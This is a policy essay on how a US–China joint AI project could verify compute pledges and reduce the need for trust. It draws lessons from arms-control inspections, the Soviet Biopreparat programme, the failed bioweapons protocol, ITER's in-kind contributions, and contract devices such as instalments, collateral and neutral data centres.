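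The treaty ended up with a list of what could be inspected. A US inspection official said, in remarks published by the National Academies, that he could inspect only the 133 activities named in its annex and only the missile systems it covered. In a joint AI project, too, a government may demand access before its own intelligence agencies have considered what a reciprocal inspection would expose. American officials who want inspectors in Chinese data centres would do well to consult US intelligence agencies first.

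### A weapons programme inside civilian institutes

Ownership mattered more for biological weapons, because the Soviet Union had used civilian institutes to hide a military programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons but has no inspection system. In 1973, a year after the Soviet Union signed the convention, its leader Leonid Brezhnev secretly ordered an expansion of the country's programme. The expansion included Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did real pharmaceutical research as well as weapons work.

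According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Biopreparat had about 38 facilities by 1990 and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, including about 9,000 key scientists and engineers. The whole weapons complex employed around 65,000. Only a small group of military officials knew its full extent, and even senior members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, did not.

In 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments doubted this explanation, and the cause remained in dispute until American scientists visited the city in 1992.

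Moscow had meanwhile begun to publish declarations, and in October 1987 it listed five laboratories under its Defence Ministry, according to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996). All five existed, but the list left out the civilian system. A visitor who checked only the declared laboratories would not have learned that others were missing.

The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who worked at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments realised that they had badly underestimated it. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992 and revealed much more, including evidence that Russia was continuing parts of the work.

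Gorbachev denied everything when Bush, by then president, and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted him. The three countries still arranged visits to one another's sites. The Soviet hosts admitted no violations. After the return visits, Soviet officials accused the United States of having an offensive programme too, although Alibek, who had been on the American tour, later wrote that he had seen no sign of one. Inspection rights could not stop a government from contradicting what its own inspectors had seen.

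### The visits of 1992 to 1996

President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in early 1992 and banned it by decree that April. But he asked a committee under Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces, to work out how to end it. Britain and the United States remained unconvinced, and in September the three governments issued a joint statement.

Russia said in the statement that it had stopped offensive research, halved the number of people in military biological programmes and cut their research budget by 30%. It invited foreign experts to help investigate Pasechnik's old institute. A copy published by the Federation of American Scientists also lists tasks for joint working groups, which would look for equipment or spare capacity that did not fit a site's stated purpose and encourage long exchanges of scientists.

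The three countries agreed to reciprocal visits to non-military sites, at any time and with unrestricted access. Leitenberg describes these as challenge inspections "with some caveats". The same rule exposed different things in each country. Russia's non-military sites included the institutes that had hidden much of the weapons programme, while those in the United States mostly belonged to owners who had commercial secrets but no weapons to hide.

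American and British teams that visited Russia in 1993 and 1994 found a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose" that still had links to the military. They never saw the Defence Ministry's laboratories, although the ministry controlled the weapons stockpiles and the main production plants. Russian visitors, by contrast, had already toured the US Army's main biological defence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and a vaccine plant that worked for the Pentagon. Leitenberg thinks the US government probably arranged that tour to persuade Russia to open laboratories outside its Defence Ministry. In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open the military sites that August, but the visits had not happened a year later.

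David Franz, an American colonel on a 1994 visit, remembered negotiators in Moscow arguing about how many laboratories each side could see, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. In an interview for the Virtual Biosecurity Center, he said the chief American negotiator had sent him next door with a Russian colonel to settle the scientific part of the text. Both were scientists, and they finished in about 20 minutes. Franz also thought his side had spent too much effort trying to force the Russians to confess.

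The process ended in 1996 without establishing whether Russia was complying. NTI attributes this to the disputes over military sites, competing political priorities and the doubtful openness of the Russian government. By then, many of the officers who had run the Soviet programme were in charge of Russia's biological defence and of the commission meant to supervise disarmament.

The biological visits failed mainly because the closed state refused to open its military sites, so they don't support the idea that private ownership was the chief obstacle. They do show that a site's stated ownership can be misleading. If a joint AI project exempted either private labs or military data centres from inspection, a government could put its secret training run in whichever was exempt.

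### The drug companies and the 2001 protocol

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added an inspection system to the treaty. Private companies had much more at stake than in the missile talks, because any large drug or vaccine plant could in theory make biological weapons.

*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000) describes where arms-control scientists and PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, agreed and disagreed. Both supported annual declarations by plants that could make weapons, and investigations when there was evidence of a violation. They disagreed about routine visits to plants that had not been accused of a violation. The scientists considered these visits essential, but the industry thought they would put trade secrets and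 a company's reputation at risk for too little benefit.

The companies' fear was reasonable. A visitor who stole a few cells of a bacterial strain could grow it at home, and a strain can represent a large share of a company's investment. A bill in Congress put the potential loss from an inspection in the billions of dollars.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose business and defence secrets. The Clinton administration had already said that the ban was not verifiable by American standards, according to the Cato Institute's *Constitutional Problems Enforcing Biological Weapons Convention*. The drug industry had helped make the worry about business secrets prominent, but the government had secrets of its own. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed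 secret American biological defence projects, some of which looked close to weapons work. There was also a dispute with countries such as Iran, which wanted the protocol to weaken Western export controls.

Some people in the industry thought the government had given up too early. In CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), 14 industry experts designed a five-day inspection of a drug plant. Inspectors would tour the site, read its records, interview staff and look for anything that made no scientific or financial sense. The company could black out confidential data unrelated to weapons, and in a routine inspection, inspectors would automatically sample only the finished product. The experts wanted to test this plan at real plants. The US government had run no such trials before deciding that inspection could not work, and by late 2004 it still had not assessed what such inspections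 could achieve, although a 1999 law required it to.

The chemical industry, by contrast, took part in trial inspections in the years before the chemical treaty and helped write the rules that protected its companies. One reason may be that chemical inspectors look for substances on a known list, and can check for them without learning much about how the plant works. Counting chips in an AI lab is more like a chemical inspection, but model weights are more like a bacterial strain, because they are extremely valuable and a thief needs only one copy.

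### Four ways to protect the inspected site

Governments and companies developed several legal devices to make inspections tolerable. The most important is managed access, which lets the inspected site hide secrets unrelated to what the inspectors are checking. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the two sides first negotiate where inspectors may go and what they may do. If the site refuses access to something, its government must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. Klotz and colleagues wanted American law to let a private site's managers make these decisions, since they know best which information is secret.

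Most of the chemical treaty's rules have a fairly clear equivalent in a data centre.

| Rule for chemical inspections | Possible equivalent in a data centre | What inspectors still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| The site may cover displays and equipment and log off computers | Staff cover screens and customers' names | What the machines are calculating |
| Inspectors may test samples only for listed chemicals | An agreed program reports only whether a chip or model meets a stated test | Whether another model exists |
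| Inspectors choose which rooms to enter at random | Inspectors choose which racks to test at random | What is in racks left out of the draw |
| The site offers other evidence if it denies access | Power and cooling records replace a visit to a closed hall | Whether the chips in the hall are working for a rival effort |

Warrants are the second protection. The chemical treaty allows a state to take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it gives access, and Congress did so in its 1998 implementing law. If an American owner refuses a routine inspection, the US government needs an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue without evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A decade earlier, Koplow had argued in *Arms Control Inspection* that some treaty inspections would need warrants and that others would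 be unconstitutional even with one.

The law also protects trade secrets by exempting confidential business information from public records requests and punishing officials who leak it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation if it takes one.

National-security exclusions are the broadest protection. Under the 1998 law, the president can refuse any chemical inspection that may threaten national security, and inspectors cannot send samples abroad for analysis. The treaty gives states no such general right of refusal. The United States' nuclear inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, in force since 2009, does contain an exclusion, which covers anything of "direct national security significance".

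The nuclear exclusion goes back to an American promise meant to make inspections fair. In the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would burden their power industries but not American companies. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to inspection too. These inspections could not show that the United States had no bombs, because it was known to have thousands, but they put a similar burden on American companies. A joint AI project could also use reciprocal inspections as a gesture of equal treatment, while relying on other evidence to find hidden chips.

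These protections have not made inspection impossible. After the Cold War, Russian and international teams visited American facilities so often that the Arms Control Association described inspections as "widespread and routine". But most of these visits were to declared sites. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection, the kind a partner would need to search for a hidden data centre.

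### What a foreign inspector could see in an American lab

No American law gives a foreign government the right to inspect an AI lab. Until Congress passed one, a Chinese inspector would see only what the lab agreed to show and US export rules allowed. That could still be a lot, because a lab that wanted to join the project could accept inspections as a condition of taking part, and its consent would make a warrant unnecessary.

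A lab that does not want to join is harder to inspect. If Congress copied the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors could probably get an administrative warrant for routine visits to declared data centres. They could count racks, test randomly chosen chips and read power meters without seeing any model weights. Congress could also try to regulate AI as closely as gun dealing or mining, where officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant. But the courts have kept that exception narrow, and the labs would sue.

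A search for an undeclared data centre would be much harder. Suppose Chinese intelligence believes that a warehouse in Texas contains 20,000 hidden chips. If the owner refuses entry, American officials would have to persuade a judge that there is probable cause for a search, perhaps with evidence that Beijing won't let the judge see because it came from Chinese spies. The judge could properly say no. China would then have good reason to suspect a violation, even though the United States might have done nothing wrong.

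A partial solution could follow the 1986 revision of the chemical draft, which opened private facilities to inspection if they supplied the government. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A similar rule could therefore cover the leading American labs, and Washington could make consent to inspection a condition of its contracts. But a lab could avoid inspection by giving up government work, and Washington would most want to exclude the data centres that served the military.

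Exclusions would have to be small to be safe. If a country with a million H100-equivalents could exclude 1% of them from inspection as military, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months, and inspectors could test all the remaining chips without finding the run. A partner might accept the exclusion if it could at least count the excluded chips and meter their power, but a defence ministry may want to keep both the number and the power use secret.

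Wording based on ownership would also work differently for China today than it did for the Soviet Union. The 1984 text would not have clearly covered DeepSeek or Alibaba, because private shareholders own much of both. China could claim that the companies were private, the United States could reply that the party controlled them, and the partners would be arguing about company law instead of inspecting chips. A rule covering any site with more than a certain number of chips, whoever owns it, avoids that argument.

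### What the European Commission can examine

Europe already has a law that lets a government examine private AI models from other countries. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand technical documents, and if those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the company's API or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

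These powers would help a partner check a delivered model more than find a hidden one. The Act exempts models that companies build only for research and have not put on the market, and it does not apply to military or national-security uses. Its rules for general-purpose models cover documents and tests, so they are little help in searching a country for undeclared data centres.

The European Commission could not automatically share its results with the other partners, because it has to protect trade secrets and source code. But the EU AI Act allows it to share confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. Under such an agreement, the Commission could examine American and Chinese models and pass on only an agreed conclusion. The United States and China would probably want similar powers over Mistral's models before they accepted Europe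 as an examiner.

### What Chinese secrecy law forbids

In China, the barrier lies instead in laws on secrecy, espionage and data. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological secrets as well as military ones, and forbids people to pass them to foreigners without permission. The revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are sensitive but are not state secrets. Since 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law has covered any documents or data related to national security and interests. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency.

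The categories are broad, so an engineer at a Chinese lab could not safely guess what a foreign inspector was allowed to hear. Without clear written permission, the engineer would do best to say nothing. However, most of these laws forbid disclosure only without approval, which the government can give. Beijing could open a data centre with an order, but a US president cannot waive a company's Fourth Amendment rights that way.

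A dispute over company audits shows how this works. A 2002 American law requires a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, China refused to let it fully inspect auditors on the mainland and in Hong Kong, citing secrecy and sovereignty. In 2020, Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the refusals continued.

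In August 2022 Beijing agreed to inspections. That autumn, more than 30 staff from the American audit regulator spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two audit firms they had chosen. In December the regulator announced that it had received complete access for the first time.

So China can relax its secrecy rules when refusing has serious enough consequences, even to allow intrusive inspections by Americans. But in the same month as the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Inspectors could choose any audits they wanted, but only from the companies that remained. If a state had pledged all its chips, a similar withdrawal would defeat the purpose, because the labs and data centres that withdrew would be the ones its partners most needed to inspect.

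## Contract terms that reduce the need for trust

Inspectors cannot catch everything or make Congress pass a budget. A contract can still limit what a partner loses when another fails to deliver, and it can penalize the failure. Before choosing such terms, the partners would have to agree on what counts as equal terms. They could all accept identical duties, or different duties that leave each equally sure of receiving what the others promised.

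### Identical duties or equal assurance

Suppose an open state and a closed state each pledge 100 units of compute. The open state has a 60% chance of delivering everything, and otherwise delivers nothing because Congress or a court stops it. The closed state is equally likely to deliver 100 units or only 20, because it may keep the rest. On average, each pledge is worth 60 units:

Open state: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

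Closed state: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

The probabilities are invented, and the equal averages hide a difference that could matter. If the project needs 110 units to be useful, it has a 60% chance of getting them, because the closed state always provides at least 20 and the outcome depends only on whether the open state delivers. If it needs 150, both states must deliver in full, and the chance falls to 30%.

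Suppose thorough inspection would raise the closed state's chance of full delivery from 50% to 75%. It would not raise the open state's chance, because inspectors cannot change a vote in Congress. Passing a law and setting aside the money in advance might raise the open state's chance from 60% to 80%, but the closed state's leaders could pass the same law and still hide chips.

| Duty that both states accept | Average value of the open state's pledge | Average value of the closed state's pledge |
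|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Thorough inspection | 60 | 80 |
| Law and funding in advance | 80 | 60 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

If both states accept the same single duty, one is better protected than the other. Accepting both duties restores the balance, but each state then takes on a burden that does little for its partner.

American companies could also hide chips, and Chinese local officials could obstruct an order from Beijing. Each state would therefore probably need both inspections and legal commitments, with more of whichever addresses its larger risk. Beijing would object to inspections that Washington did not face, as Moscow did in 1984. It might be easier to agree on a common standard, such as an 80% chance of full delivery, and let each state negotiate how to convince its partners that it meets the standard.

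### Credit for what arrives

A simple protection is to give a state votes and computing time only for what it has delivered and its partners have tested. The best example is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Euratom covers 45.46% of the construction cost and the others 9.09% each. The members provide more than 80% of the estimated cost as components, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). These are contributions in kind, meaning equipment, services or people instead of money.

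ITER's members agreed in advance on a value for each component, and a member gets that much credit whether the component costs more or less to make. The values are in ITER Units of Account, a currency that exists only for this purpose. One unit was worth $1,000 in January 1989 and €2,082 in 2024. The ITER Organization says it uses the unit because exchange rates, wages and material prices can change dramatically over ten years of construction.

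An ITER member receives credit only when ITER validates that the member has reached an agreed milestone, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). Auditors from all seven members check the accounts together, so an American and a Russian both signed off on what China had contributed. ITER then evens out the shares with cash, so a member that has supplied less equipment pays more money.

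The table shows the position at the end of 2024. It counts parts that Japan supplies on Europe's behalf as European.

| Member | Agreed share | Share of equipment credits | Cash requested in 2024 | Share of all recorded contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 46.8% | €154 million | 45.2% |
| China | 9.1% | 10.5% | €31 million | 9.4% |
| India | 9.1% | 10.2% | €39 million | 9.7% |
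| Japan | 9.1% | 9.3% | €24 million | 8.5% |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 9.6% | €38 million | 9.4% |
| Russia | 9.1% | 7.4% | €39 million | 8.6% |
| United States | 9.1% | 6.1% | €62 million | 9.2% |

Counting both cash and equipment, the United States and China have each contributed slightly more than their agreed share to ITER. Counting equipment alone would make the United States look like a defaulter and China like a model partner. China had also paid €40 million early. ITER is therefore some evidence that party-states honour pledges when everyone can see whether they are fulfilled, although a fusion experiment is much less sensitive than an AI lab.

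A joint AI project could copy most of this system but would need a different unit, because a chip loses value as faster ones appear, while a magnet is as useful to ITER in 2026 as in 2024. The contract would need a formula that reduces the credit for a given chip every few months. Otherwise, states would have a reason to deliver late and send old stock.

Delivered parts can also be defective. ITER had to repair sections of its reactor's vacuum vessel and thermal shield, which interrupted that part of the assembly for nearly two years. A project could withhold, say, a tenth of the credit for chips until they had run reliably for several months.

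This rule works best for fixed-amount pledges. In the example, a closed state that delivers 20 units gets credit for 20, and everyone can see the shortfall. Under a full pledge, it could claim that 20 was all it had. The rule would not expose the lie, but the state would lose four-fifths of the votes and computing time it could have had. Forethought builds in a similar incentive by tying votes to equity and equity to investment. A state that expected to win the race alone would probably accept the loss.

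### What happened when Congress stopped paying

ITER was formally established on 24 October 2007, and within about two months Congress cut off the American contribution. The Bush administration had asked for $160 million for 2008. Congress provided nothing for the contribution and $10.7 million for related research, and it barred the Energy Department from making up the difference with other fusion money, as AIP reported.

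*Impacts of H.R. 2764, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008*, an assessment attributed to the DOE Office of Science, described this as a default on American commitments. It predicted that the United States would lose credibility as a partner in large research projects and that up to 40 people would lose their jobs. AIP's *Impacts of FY 2008 Funding on DOE Office of Science Programs* reprints the text with a warning that it did not come from the department and might change.

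On 10 January 2008, the department's science chief, Raymond Orbach, wrote to ITER's director that the United States was "firmly committed" to its obligations, according to World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter*. He was probably sincere, but he had no money to send. In February 2009, House and Senate negotiators agreed on $124 million. By then, the American team had struggled for two years to keep even a minimal staff, according to *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009).

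A decade later, Congress again cut the annual US contribution, roughly halving it in the 2017 and 2018 budgets, according to *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts* (2017). The American office laid off 17 subcontractors and rearranged its work so that the most urgent parts would still arrive on time.

Congress argued over funding for ITER, the international fusion reactor, partly because the United States had promised a share of the cost rather than a fixed sum. In 2005 officials expected the US contribution to cost $1.1 billion and to be complete by 2013. By 2014 the estimate was $3.9 billion, with completion in 2032, according to AIP's summary of *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A joint AI project that committed each member to a fixed share of an unknown cost would invite the same arguments in Congress.

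Even so, the United States did better here than with the Green Climate Fund. It paid late, but by the end of 2024 it had caught up with its agreed share and owed no overdue cash. One likely reason is that contributions in kind pay for work in American factories and laboratories, so some members of Congress have an incentive to defend them. The agreement also discourages members from leaving. Any member except Europe can withdraw after ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost.

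One member's delays can be expensive for the others. ITER's director, Bernard Bigot, told a congressional hearing in 2018 that one missing component "will stop the whole project", AIP reported. The reactor was originally due to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2018. The members moved that date to 2025 and then adopted a new plan with a later start, according to Nuclear Engineering International. American budget cuts caused only a small part of the delay. The pandemic, difficult new parts and the repairs also contributed. In October 2025, European auditors put the cost of Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026).

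Recent progress has been much better. Fusion for Energy, Europe's ITER agency, met 91% of its milestones in 2025, by its own count (*F4E Highlights 2025*, 2026). In July 2026, workers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main modules almost six months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). Europe has since finished the last of its five vessel sections (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026).

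An AI project could avoid some of ITER's vulnerability because chips are largely interchangeable. ITER's reactor cannot run with only eight of its nine vessel sections, whereas a data centre with 90% of its chips can do about 90% of the work. To keep this advantage, the partners should not let any one partner become the only supplier of something essential, such as the software that links the chips.

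Russia's experience with ITER suggests that a joint AI project should also have a rule for contributions that one member sends and another member's laws or banks block. Russia remains a member of ITER despite European sanctions, and Europe still relies on its expertise and technology, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). In December 2024 Russia sent ITER €22.7 million, but the transfer was rejected "for compliance reasons". Without a rule for such cases, the United States could refuse an export licence and then penalise China for delivering too little.

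### Exchanging in instalments

Two partners who exchange 100 units all at once each risk losing all 100. If they exchange 10 units at a time and test each batch before sending the next, neither can lose more than 10. If a closed state planned to deliver only 20 units, its partner would have sent 30 by the time it noticed, and would be 10 short, rather than the 80 it would have lost in a single exchange.

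However, instalments also give a democracy more opportunities to stop. Suppose the ten batches are a year apart and Congress has a 95% chance of approving each one. The chance that it approves all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The chance of full delivery is the same as in the original example, but the average delivery rises to about 76 units because some batches usually arrive even when full delivery fails. Congress could make full delivery more likely by approving all the money at the start and letting a neutral bank release it batch by batch. The partner would then keep the protection of small batches without depending on ten separate votes.

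Exchanging in batches deters cheating less as the exchange nears its end. Suppose two states exchange ten batches of 10 units, and each state values a unit it receives at 1.5 and a unit it gives up at 1. A state that cheats on the first batch saves 10 but loses nine later exchanges with a net gain of 5 each, or 45 in total. If it cheats on the ninth batch, it still saves 10 but loses only 5. Its partner, expecting this, might stop at the eighth batch, which gives the first state a reason to stop even earlier. In theory, this reasoning could keep the exchange from starting at all. The partners could prevent this by making later access to the project's models depend on completing the exchange.

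Instalments do little for a full pledge, because a state could deliver every batch it had declared and keep the rest hidden.

### Assets held as security

Partners could also require one another to put up something they would lose by breaking the deal. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed such "hostages" in a 1983 article on trade. A supplier that builds a plant to serve a single customer will lose money if the customer cancels. The customer can reassure the supplier by putting up an asset that it forfeits if it cancels without good reason.

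If a partner can be sure of noticing a missed delivery, the security only has to be worth as much as the delivery. It would take 100 units to secure a single exchange of 100, but only 10 to secure ten batches of 10. Hidden chips require much more, because the state may never get caught. To deter it, the security has to be worth at least:

Value of what it hides ÷ chance that its partners find out

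If a state hides 80 units, an 80% chance of detection requires security of 100 units, while a 20% chance requires 400, four times the entire pledge. Security can therefore make up for mediocre inspection, but it is impractical when there is almost no inspection.

The security also works differently on an open state. The prospect of forfeiting some chips will not change the ruling of a judge who blocks a transfer, but the security would still compensate China for the failure. Congress might hesitate to cancel funding if that meant losing something the country had already paid for.

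Williamson warned that whoever holds collateral may be tempted to find an excuse to keep it. The safest collateral is therefore valuable to the giver but worthless to the holder. Working chips are a bad choice because a rival would want them. Chips that the holder can disable but not use are much better.

Harack and colleagues describe chips that would work only while they kept receiving licences, which a state would lose if it left the agreement. If each side controlled the licences for some of the other's chips, both would be vulnerable, a situation the paper compares to mutual nuclear deterrence. Several parties could share the power to grant licences, but if all of them had to agree, any one could shut the chips down, and so could an attacker who destroyed a single key. A voting rule would be safer. The scheme also depends on security features that a government might be able to break.

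### A data centre on neutral ground

The partners could put their chips in a neutral data centre, in a third country or controlled by an international body, instead of holding one another's property. Both sides would check the hardware and guard the building, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed.

The need for trust depends partly on who could seize the chips. A data centre in the United States could have Chinese guards and legal protections like an embassy's, but the US government could still take it by force. Even without seizing it, the government could control which people and equipment reached the site and monitor the signals that came out. Harack and colleagues argue that any agreement has to plan for the possibility that the host will withdraw and keep what is on its soil. A host with no strong ties to either side has less reason to do so.

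A state that quits the agreement also loses access to any chips it has placed in the neutral centre, so its partners have some reason to believe it will stay. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could move more of their compute there gradually and in step with one another. This combines instalments with security, because each batch makes the next one safer to send.

States could transfer compute in step without transferring equal amounts. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the United States about seven times as many. If each sent 400,000, China would be risking about 20% of its compute and the United States about 3%, so the United States would have far less to lose by abandoning the deal. For both to be equally committed, each would have to send the same share of its total, but partners could only estimate each other's totals.

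Harack and colleagues think a centre that only runs tests would give its host little power, especially if there were several in different countries. A centre that trained the project's most advanced model would be much more tempting to its host. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy its computers in an emergency, which would protect secrets but also let either partner sabotage the project. Forethought's kill switches, meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once they have produced AGI, carry the same risk.

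Harack and colleagues say construction could start immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. The chips would also need American export licences, and a host would have to supply a great deal of electricity.

### Weights cannot be given back

These terms all work better for chips than for anything a state can copy. When a deal ends, a partner can give back chips, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, and its researchers cannot unlearn a method.

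| Term | Chips | Weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit after testing | Works well | Works for a minimum standard, but cannot show that the state has no better model | Works for methods the project can reproduce |
| Instalments | Limit the loss to one batch | Offer little protection, because one file can contain the whole model | Allow one method at a time, but nobody can take it back |
| Security | Can consist of chips that stop working if their owner leaves | Requires another asset, since returning the file proves nothing | Requires another asset |
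| Neutral data centre | Makes it costly to leave | Can contain new models, but not copies a state already has | Cannot contain what staff remember |

ITER does not face this difficulty because its members want the knowledge to spread. Each hopes to use what it learns in its own fusion programme, so the others expect it to copy designs.

The partners could pool chips, train new models inside the neutral centre and let every member use them there, while each keeps its existing models at home. The project would start from a weaker position, but no partner could leave with another's best model. This would be more practical than sharing weights and having each state post chips as collateral against misusing them. A state could misuse the weights in a secret lab, where the chance of detection is low, so the collateral would have to be large.

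Know-how would still leak, because people from all the labs would have to work together to train a good model. The partners could delay the most sensitive exchanges until each had many chips to lose by leaving. A state that left after that would still keep what it had learned, so the loss would not deter it if a single training method were worth more to it than the chips.

### Buying shares instead

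Letting other countries own part of the labs is another way to reduce reliance on pledges. Under a proposal called open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI under a host government's rules, and people, companies and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host would probably be the United States. A rival such as China could invest too, perhaps with a 20% limit on any one country's stake.

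The lab would stay where it is, so no government would have to hand it over. Shareholders would receive profits and some votes under company law, which is older and better tested than any AI treaty. Wealthy and powerful investors in many countries would also have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover. Under the proposal, the host would also promise not to nationalise the company, and some of the company's data centres would be located abroad as security, in Williamson's sense. If the host broke its promise, other governments could seize those centres, or perhaps jointly disable important hardware.

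The host would still keep most of the power. It could ban foreign sales of the company's best models or halt development altogether. Anthropic's shareholders could not have prevented the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. Votes may also not be proportional to investment, since the proposal allows some shares to carry a thousand times as many votes as others and lets the company reserve those shares for citizens of approved countries. DeepSeek's investors have already accepted a similar arrangement.

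The United States could also freeze a large Chinese stake in an American lab as easily as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Unless Americans could invest in Chinese labs on similar terms, China would have assets at risk without holding comparable American assets in return. The United States currently restricts such investment and can block Chinese purchases of stakes in American companies on security grounds.

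Owning shares also would not show what a state was doing in secret. China could own 20% of an American company, trust the US government to respect its property and still build a rival system to avoid depending on foreign technology. The proposal allows for this possibility. Its shareholders would get a share of the profits and a limited say in how one company behaved, but not the monopoly that a full pledge is meant to create.
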